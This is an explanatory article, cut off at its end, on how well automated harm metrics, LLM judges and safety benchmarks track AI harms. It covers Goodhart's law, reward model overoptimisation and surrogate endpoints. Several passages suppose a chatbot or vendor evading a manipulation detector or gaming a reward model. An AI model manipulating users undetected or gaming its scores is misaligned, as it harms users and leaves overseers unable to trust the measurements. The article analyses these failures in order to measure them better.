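# How well automated metrics track AI harms that no instrument can sense

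## What a harm metric is, and what is missing when there is no physical signal

A harm metric is a number, computed by rule or by software, that is used to represent the amount of a harm. Companies that run AI systems and the regulators who oversee them often describe the harm those systems do with such numbers, like the share of chatbot replies that software labels manipulative or a model's score on a set of dangerous requests. Pollution control is a natural model for such metrics because an instrument can continuously measure how much of a harmful substance leaves a chimney.

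US rules require power plants to continuously monitor and report their emissions of sulphur dioxide, carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and instruments in the smokestack measure most of these emissions, according to *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources*, a page of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The instruments record the concentration of the pollutant and the volume of exhaust flowing past, though some plants may use alternative methods. Sulphur dioxide is a physical signal, meaning a quantity that an instrument can sense without anyone having to judge what it means. Anyone who doubts a monitor can check it against another instrument. Method 6C (EPA, 2016) is a reference procedure for measuring sulphur dioxide in stack exhaust, and it is used to test the monitors' performance.

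A separate body of research links sulphur dioxide concentrations to illness. According to EPA, short-term exposure to the gas can cause respiratory effects, in particular worse asthma. Part of the evidence comes from controlled studies in which the airways of exercising people with asthma narrowed, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' (2019) summary of EPA's 2017 assessment. For long-term exposure, EPA found the causal evidence only suggestive. The regulator can therefore test the link between the reading and the gas separately from the link between the gas and the illness.

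A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can be set to flag manipulative replies from a chatbot, but nothing in a reply corresponds to the gas. Its labels reflect what the people who marked its training examples or wrote its instructions considered manipulation. Two careful readers may disagree about whether "you'll regret it if you leave now" is manipulation or fair warning, and no second instrument can settle the disagreement. There is also no established curve that relates the number of flagged replies a person reads to damage such as money lost or decisions regretted. Manipulation is a construct, the abstract thing a measurement aims to capture, and the flag is a proxy, something measured in its place.

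### AI harms that do have meters

Some harms from AI leave a physical signal that can be measured, as chimney smoke does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines which of the costs that AI imposes on outsiders, which economists call externalities, a government could tax. A tax needs something to count, and electricity and water are the easy cases because utilities already record how much a data centre uses.

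Even so, the meter measures only how much electricity or water a data centre uses, and it does not separate AI work from ordinary cloud computing. Whether neighbours face higher bills or a strained water supply also depends on the local grid and on how scarce water is. One Ohio utility told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, and rising data-centre demand was only part of the reason.

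The other externalities on their list are harder, some because their cause is difficult to establish. When a firm cuts jobs after adopting AI, displacement is difficult to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth. Carbon emissions are physical, like sulphur dioxide, but AI's share of the damage is difficult to trace. Other harms are difficult to observe. Leaked personal data may do nothing until someone misuses it, and nobody knows in advance which of a model's hacking abilities attackers will exploit. Discrimination is both hard to observe in one person's case and hard to attribute to one system. Faivre and Cen suspect that rights-based harms such as discrimination and privacy loss may be poor candidates for a tax. They point out that a poor proxy taxes harmful activity too lightly or burdens useful activity for no reason.

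### From a concept to a score

When no meter can measure something, someone has to construct a measure of it. Social scientists have done this for ideology, democracy and media bias for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of task, and they adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The instrument is the means of observing them, such as a classifier, guidelines for human annotators or a scoring rule. The score is the result of applying the instrument to data.

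Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good hypothetical case. The background concept is broad and includes grief when a company retires a favourite model, spending evenings with the chatbot instead of friends, and being unable to make small decisions alone. People also disagree about where dependence starts. If a housebound widower talks to a chatbot for two hours a day, his daughter might think he is dependent on it, while his doctor might think the chatbot is good for him.

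To systematize the concept, an evaluator has to choose a definition. One possible definition would call users dependent to the extent that they turn to the chatbot for comfort when a friend is available, feel distress when they cannot reach it, and have tried to cut down and failed. Each of these becomes an indicator, a variable that records how often it happens. The definition also needs a rule for combining the three, which might add them up or require all three in the same month. This definition already excludes the person who cannot make small decisions alone. Users, policymakers or psychologists could object to that without knowing any programming, and for Wallach and colleagues this is a main reason to write the definition down as a separate step.

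The instrument might be an LLM judge, a language model instructed to read each conversation and count statements of the three kinds. The definition concerns a person's life, but the judge receives only a transcript. If a user has stopped calling friends but never mentions it, the judge has nothing to count. Distress during an outage occurs while the chatbot is off, so there is no conversation to read at the time.

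Finally, suppose the judge processes a sample of March conversations and flags 0.7% of users. The meaning of that rate depends on whether the sample includes minors or people writing in Hindi, and on whether heavy users had more chances to be flagged than light users.

Machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. The crowdworkers had only a high-level definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, trace validity problems in three published fairness metrics to the same skipped step.

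### Reliability, validity and error rates

Any score can be judged on whether it repeats and whether it is right. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls the first property reliability, the degree to which similar inputs, possibly at different times, give similar outputs. It describes the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teaching effectiveness scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. But a score can easily be reliable without being right. A script that counts the word "love" in chat logs returns the same number every time, but that number is a poor measure of users' dependence on a chatbot.

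Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that depends on context, as does *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their scheme to LLM judges. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. A dependence score has face validity if the flagged conversations look plausible to a reader, and content validity if it covers the relevant parts of the construct and only those. Wallach and colleagues give an example from measuring demeaning text, where a list of linguistic patterns has a content gap if it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

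Three further kinds of evidence come from comparing numbers. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it does not just track a different construct, so a dependence score that rose and fell with hours of use would be suspect. Predictive validity means that it predicts a related outcome that was not used to compute it, such as how users fare after the service closes. The sixth kind, hypothesis validity, is similar and means that the scores should fit what researchers already know about the construct. The last, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the measure. For example, a company that suppresses everything its classifier labels demeaning may also block replies to a disabled user who wants help writing about her own life.

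Agreement between measures can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest, so it would probably correlate well with other scores built on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an independent standard, such as a later outcome. Some disciplines treat it as separate from construct validity, and others treat it as part of construct validity. For AI harms, such a standard is usually hard to find, so evaluators commonly use expert opinion instead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge of mental-health replies to teenagers with an expert on 30 items and found exact agreement on 77%. They disagreed mainly where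 the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. The sample is small, and the expert's opinion is only an indirect measure of what happens to a teenager.

When a standard does exist, two figures describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Together with prevalence, the share of conversations in which the harm occurs, they fix the number a company would report:

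flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

When a harm is rare, most of the conversations a detector flags are false positives. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 others. That is a rate of about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true prevalence. Halving the number of manipulative conversations would reduce the flags from 1,089 to about 1,045, a drop of 4%. Improving specificity to 99.5% would reduce them by 46%, even if the amount of manipulation stayed the same.

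A detector can look for process harm or outcome harm. Process harm is wrongful treatment by the system, such as a manipulative tactic, and outcome harm is the resulting damage to the person. Either can occur without the other. A guilt-tripping reply may not affect the user, while a year of kind, accurate replies may leave someone unable to cope without them. Software that analyzes transcripts is mostly limited to looking for process harm.

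### What the common metrics count

Most automated harm metrics belong to one of five families. It helps to identify the numerator and denominator of each.

| Family | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or LLM-judge rate | Replies or conversations that receive a harm label from the software | All those it scored |
| Harm benchmark | Test prompts that draw a response the scoring procedure fails | The prompts in the set |
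| Group disparity statistic | The gap between groups in some rate, such as approvals or errors | The members of each group in the data |
| User ratings | Thumbs-down clicks, low scores, complaints | Users who chose to respond |
| Incident counts | Events that someone noticed, wrote up and submitted | Nothing; there is no denominator |

A classifier may make more errors on some groups' speech than on others'. Truong and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that toxicity measures neglected dialect and cultural context and flagged speech from minority groups twice as much as other content. With such measures, a higher flagging rate in one community may reflect how its members write.

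A harm benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring procedure, and it involves no users. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass/fail rates, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They contrast such scores with temperature, whose scale has physical anchors such as the freezing point of water. Without an anchor, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. They also show that a benchmark's failure rate can be very different from the rate of failures in use. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 95.1% of the hate and toxicity prompts in one test, so it failed on nearly 5%. Such requests made up about 0.14% of a large collection of real chats, so the implied exposure is around 7 in every 100,000 queries.

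To measure disparity between groups, someone must decide which rate to compare. Demographic parity requires that every group receive favourable decisions equally often. US employment guidance uses a looser version, the 80% rule. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give a hiring example: if the most successful group gets offers 25% of the time, every other group should get them at least 20% of the time. Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. Calibration requires that the same prediction mean the same thing in each group. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because it violated equalised odds, and its maker replied that it satisfied calibration. When the groups' underlying rates differ, no score can satisfy both, except in special cases such as a predictor that makes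 no errors. The dispute was more about the meaning of fairness, the systematized concept, than about the statistics.

User ratings have the advantage of coming from the people affected, but they measure satisfaction, not harm. A user who was flattered by a chatbot into a bad decision may rate the conversation highly, at least at first.

Incident counts come closest to measuring outcome harm, since an entry usually starts with something that happened to somebody. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that uses a language model to rate the severity of each report in the AI Incident Database across 13 types of harm. The public and experts submit the cases. MIT warns of sampling bias from voluntary reporting and notes that a scale for single incidents does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. A rise in the count could mean more harm or more people filing reports.

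### A proxy worked through: cost in place of medical need

The best-documented failure of a proxy in this field comes from American health care. Hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex conditions for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one widely used product. The hospital they worked with automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

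The hospital wanted to identify patients' medical needs, but the software predicted their total medical spending over the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more to treat, insurers keep good spending records, and the rest of the industry did the same. The software did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested it on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They asked whether, at a given risk score R, the average of some outcome Y is the same for both groups:

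E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only cost, which the software was predicting, would have passed the software. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that probably include barriers to getting care and distrust of doctors. Because cost depends on both illness and access to care, accurate cost predictions understated the needs of people with less access.

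The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only the target. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Compared with the patients selected by total cost, those selected by chronic conditions accounted for less of all spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but more of all active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%). A hospital that mainly wants to save money might therefore prefer to predict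 total cost, and making the predictors more accurate would not resolve that disagreement about the goal.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. After the researchers and the company changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

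The error arose without anyone gaming the metric, so Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, is an additional problem. A second set of measurements that did not depend on spending, including physical signals such as blood pressure and blood sugar, exposed the error. An evaluator who suspects a similar error in a manipulation score has no physical signal to check it against.

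### Three separate questions

Arguments about harm metrics often conflate what the number counts, who produces it, and what that party stands to gain or lose. Jacobs and Wallach use height to separate the three. Height is easy to measure, and a ruler gives small errors that average out over repeated readings. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The quantity is the same in both cases, but on the websites people report their own height and have something to gain by exaggerating it.

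Emissions rules guard against biased reporting even for a gas that instruments can sense. Power plants operate their own monitors and have reasons to prefer a low reading, so EPA requires quality tests, makes plants use an outside testing body for accuracy audits, and screens the data for signs of under-reporting. An AI company that scores its own chatbot with its own LLM judge, shortly before a regulator decides whether the product may stay on sale, has three problems: it runs the test, it supplies the judge, and it has a stake in the result. Having an outside laboratory with no interest in the result run the same judge would solve the first and third, but the score would still measure whatever it measured before.

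## What theory predicts when a proxy is rewarded

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people in Britain held followed incomes and interest rates quite closely. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. The relationship broke down in 1972 and 1973, when lending and deposits grew far faster than Goodhart's equation predicted. He later attributed much of the gap to the new policy, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest.

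In 1975 Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied social programmes, reached a similar view at about the same time as Goodhart. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more the indicator tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

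*Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's law from Goodhart's law. Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with inferences that stop holding when the rules change. A developer that games its manipulation score illustrates Campbell's concern. If a regulator caps the score and honest developers respond by cutting all conversations short, the score may no longer track harm as it did before, which is closer to Goodhart's concern.

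### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects any inexact metric. Suppose a company trains forty versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the lowest manipulation score. That version is probably less manipulative than average, but its test conversations also likely happened to suit the judge.

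In extremal failure, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In ordinary transcripts, replies that refer a distressed user to a helpline may well be better than those that don't, so an evaluator might count referrals. A chatbot trained heavily to raise that count could answer every mention of a bad day with a helpline number, and the evaluator would have no data on how that affects people. Physical instruments have the same weakness. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

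Causal failure happens when an intervention changes the metric through something other than the harm. Complaints about a chatbot may track the harm closely as long as users can find the complaint button. A company that moves the button three menus deep will receive fewer complaints about the same amount of harm. This can happen even if everyone perfectly understood how complaints related to harm before the move.

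Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goal. Suppose a regulator approves any chatbot that a published classifier scores below some threshold, and a vendor earns money from long sessions. The vendor can search for phrases that keep people talking but that the classifier does not flag. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the vendor picks its own metric after seeing the regulator's. The vendor's metric may be uncorrelated with the vendor's goal across all possible chatbots but correlated with it among those the regulator approves.

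*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional error as the easiest kind to beat, since an evaluator can correct for noise with Bayes' rule, and extremal error as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional error is beside the point of Goodhart's law, because the law suggests things going wrong unexpectedly. The objection is reasonable, but the regressional case is the easiest to calculate and gives a baseline for the others.

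### Selecting the highest score

Let a model's safety score M be the sum of its true safety S and an independent error E. Suppose that S and E both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true safety of a model with a given score is then

E[S | M] = M × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E)) = M/2

A company that selects a model with a score of M = 4 should expect its true safety to be S = 2. About one model in 430 scores that high. If the company could observe true safety and selected the top one in 430 on that basis, it would get models with S above 2.8.

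An evaluator who knows the two variances can halve every score. But estimating the variance of E requires comparing scores with true safety, and no instrument makes that comparison possible for manipulation. Running the same judge again does not help if it repeats its mistakes. A second judge whose errors were independent of the first's would score the selected model at 2 on average.

Normal distributions make very large errors practically impossible. Suppose instead that the score equals true safety exactly for 999 models in 1,000, and that the judge mistakenly gives the remaining one 10 extra points because of its phrasing. This metric looks better by the usual check, correlation with true safety, which is 0.95 compared with 0.71 for the metric with normal errors. If a company picks the top scorer out of 5,000 models, the winner's true safety averages about 2.6 with normal errors. With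 the loophole, about five models get the bonus and one of them wins, with true safety averaging about 1.2, even though a model without the bonus has true safety of about 3.7.

The loophole is a crude version of a heavy tail. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens as the required score t rises without limit. They write the score as true utility V plus an independent error X. If the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V,

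E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

so the most demanding selection yields a system no better than average. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected utility keeps growing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce replies that score highly on a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. They usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same replies. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may offer no protection. The language model can raise its average reward to any level by very rarely producing a reply that the reward model enormously overrates, and doing so hardly changes the probabilities.

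Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on thousands of random and generated texts and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. The theorem that makes light tails reassuring also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice. An upper limit on the reward also rules out the catastrophic case. Many harm metrics have such a limit because they reward a low flag rate, which cannot fall below zero. However, a chatbot that manipulates people but always evades the detector would score zero, the same as one that never manipulates anyone.

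El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give rough limits on how selective one can safely be when choosing candidates by a metric. If errors are normally distributed and the metric's correlation with the goal is 0.99, their approximation implies that the metric remains informative among the top one in 50 billion candidates. If errors instead follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution common in economics and networks, the limit at the same correlation is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also warn that a recommendation algorithm changes its users' preferences, and that this feedback may produce heavy tails that a test on a fixed dataset would miss.

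Most of these results assume the error is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and distinguish four outcomes of tightening selection on the metric.

| Outcome | Correlation between metric and goal among top scorers | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
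| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The example with normal errors is benign because expected safety still rises by half a point for each extra point of M, even among the very top scorers, where M hardly distinguishes one model from another. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome is still benign when goal and error are correlated, if both are normal and the goal varies more than the error.

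In one example of the strong form, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. The expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the required score and b describes the tail. With b = 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A higher b means a lighter tail but a faster decline in this example, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much the goal falls. Manipulation scores could plausibly behave this way, because a judge may be most likely to mistake skilful manipulation for warmth.

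### A firm that can reduce harm or hide it

An analysis of selection among finished AI models doesn't cover what a firm does once it knows what is rewarded. The standard economics papers on this are Holmström and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and Baker (1992), *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. A simplified version of their models takes only a few lines.

Suppose that a chatbot firm can put effort a into reducing manipulation and effort b into evading the detector. The metric credits it with a + kb points, so k is the number of points that a unit of evasion earns for every point from a unit of real improvement. Effort costs (a² + b²)/2, and the firm receives w per point. It therefore maximises

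w(a + kb) − (a² + b²)/2

The firm increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = w and b = kw. The metric improves by w(1 + k²), but only w of that is real improvement. The real share is 1/(1 + k²), which is half when k = 1 and a fifth when k = 2.

Doubling the reward doubles both the real improvement and the evasion, so harm falls, but the firm's efforts can cost more than the benefits are worth. Suppose each unit of a is worth 10 to society and evasion is worth nothing. With k = 2, a regulator that pays the full value (w = 10) gets benefits of 100 from efforts that cost the firm 250. The best reward is 10/(1 + k²) = 2, which gives benefits of 20 at a cost of 10. Baker's general result is similar: the less closely a measure follows real value when effort changes, the weaker the reward for it should be.

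Holmström and Milgrom also consider tasks that compete for the same person's time. If the cost is (a + b)²/2, each hour spent on evasion raises the cost of an hour spent on safety. With k = 2, the firm then puts all its effort into evasion, and the metric improves by 4w while the harm stays the same. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage rather than reward the measurable task.

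### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3-generation language models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

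They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the model's own parameters change. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

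Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell, because with such noise expected true quality always rises with the proxy score. Either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of failure caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, because optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

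The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment did not measure any gap between its labels and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the paper warns that its formulas may not hold for models that can.

Researchers later tried to make the proxy more robust. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised conservatively, for example against the lowest of their scores. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and, when combined with a small KL penalty, in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce the problem without removing it, because all the reward models in an ensemble may make similar errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues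 (2024) found similar over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

### Proxy failure as a general theory

In colonial Hanoi, French officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so residents cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same mechanism operates in brains, markets and evolution. A regulator cannot fully observe its goal, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy. Whenever the proxy is imperfect, this creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal. They call the result proxy failure. Their term for the cycle in which the regulator repairs the proxy and the agents adapt again is a proxy treadmill.

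The regulator in this theory need not be a person, and the agents need not intend anything. A peahen that chooses mates by their tails is a regulator, and the peacocks are agents that do not plan their tails. Similarly, if engineers at an AI company try twenty training recipes and keep the one with the fewest flagged replies, they could be selecting partly for evasion of the detector, even if they all want a safer chatbot.

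*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains why proxies are imperfect. People need them by a deadline and on a budget, so a proxy cannot include outcomes that appear later. For instance, a score that a company needs before next month's launch cannot include emotional dependence that takes two years to develop. It also argues that any proxy becomes a target once people compete on it.

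The journal published about twenty commentaries. Some accept the theory and extend it. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024), for example, applies it to measures of animal welfare. Others dispute the examples. According to one commentary, runaway sexual selection and the competition among newborn marsupials are not failures, and costs are important to how well biological proxies work. That emphasis on costs is compatible with the two-effort model, in which the damage comes from evasion that takes little effort.

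One commentator makes a more basic objection, that no single standard can express an idea such as justice or safety. On this view, the Hanoi rat count was one of many exploitative colonial practices, so calling it a faulty proxy misses what was going on. The objection is serious for AI harms because the theory describes a proxy drifting away from a goal, and people who disagree about what counts as manipulation will also disagree about whether a score has drifted. According to another commentary, organisations adopted metrics partly because they distrusted subjective judgement, which can be unjust in its own way. Replacing a gamed score with an official's impression could therefore introduce a different kind of corruption.

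### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a more precise theory of when a proxy can stand in for an outcome. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a trial uses in place of what patients care about, such as survival, usually because it is available sooner. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Statisticians usually express the idea as four criteria:

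- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome.

The last criterion is the demanding one. In symbols,

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The criterion requires that, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received does not change the prognosis. For a chatbot, the treatment could be a round of retraining, the surrogate the number of flagged replies a user receives, and the outcome the harm to that user. If retraining teaches the chatbot to manipulate people in ways the detector misses, users of the retrained version will be worse off than users of the old version who received the same number of flagged replies, and the metric will fail the criterion. The same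 metric could still pass for a different treatment, such as a filter that blocks whole topics, so a metric has to be validated for each kind of intervention.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST randomised patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs apparently provoked fatal heart rhythms. Extra heartbeats are a physical signal that doctors could count accurately with an electrocardiogram, but even an accurate count did not make it safe to assume that reducing the extra beats would reduce the risk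 of death.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes three ways it can arise. The treatment may harm people through a path that doesn't involve the surrogate, as in CAST. Something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom the surrogate has little effect on the outcome.

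A company could easily miss the last of these on its dashboard. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each get two flagged replies a week, and these replies harm only the 100 most vulnerable users. If retraining cuts the rate to one a week for the other 900 users but raises it to four for the vulnerable 100, the weekly total falls by 35%, from 2,000 to 1,300, even though the vulnerable users get twice as many harmful replies.

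### When a rewarded proxy stays useful

In the two-effort model, rewarding a metric still reduces harm, and a regulator can increase the share of the metric's improvement that is real by making evasion more expensive. If evasion costs cb²/2, the firm chooses b = kw/c, and the real share is 1/(1 + k²/c). With k = 2, audits and penalties that raise c from 1 to 8 increase this share from a fifth to two thirds. This works only if auditors can tell evasion from improvement, which is harder when the evidence is a change in a chatbot's tone than when it is a tampered sensor.

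Replacing the metric regularly helps against extremal failure. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into r rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log r to the gold score if α and β stay constant. New reward models do not reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

Campbell expected that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem. The experiments with ensembles suggest that this depends on whether the indicators make different mistakes, so five LLM judges built on the same model may be little better than one. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends using evaluators with different incentives and keeping several metrics separate, since a combined score hides trade-offs. It also proposes that every benchmark expire unless someone has recently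 confirmed that it still tracks what it is meant to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and benchmark gains that do not appear in real use.

Checking for that last sign requires an outcome measure that nobody is paid to improve. A reference instrument can provide one for a sulphur dioxide monitor. The nearest equivalent for manipulation might be follow-up interviews with a random sample of users not chosen by the company, held often enough to reveal when their results diverge from the flag rate. The interviews would have to stay out of the reward formula, or companies would start to optimise for them too.

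## Tests of the instruments: do harm benchmarks and automated judges measure one thing?

Most harm benchmarks have never been shown to track the harms they are meant to measure. Theories of proxy failure usually start with a metric that does track its goal fairly well, until someone gains from improving it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, covering abilities such as reasoning as well as safety. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they are meant to measure concepts like "harmlessness".

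Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79, or 38%, based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. About a third stated which risks they left out. 68% tested single exchanges, which cannot reveal a harm that builds over months, such as emotional dependence.

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate such systems. The practitioners often could not use the publicly available instruments for measuring representational harms, which include stereotyping and demeaning descriptions of a group. Some instruments did not meaningfully measure what the practitioners wanted to know, and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from adopting others that would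 have been useful.

### Swapping the prompts and swapping the scorer

The scorer in a harm benchmark often consists of an LLM judge, its instructions, and the threshold for calling a reply unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recombined the prompts and scorers of five popular benchmarks of this kind. All five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree.

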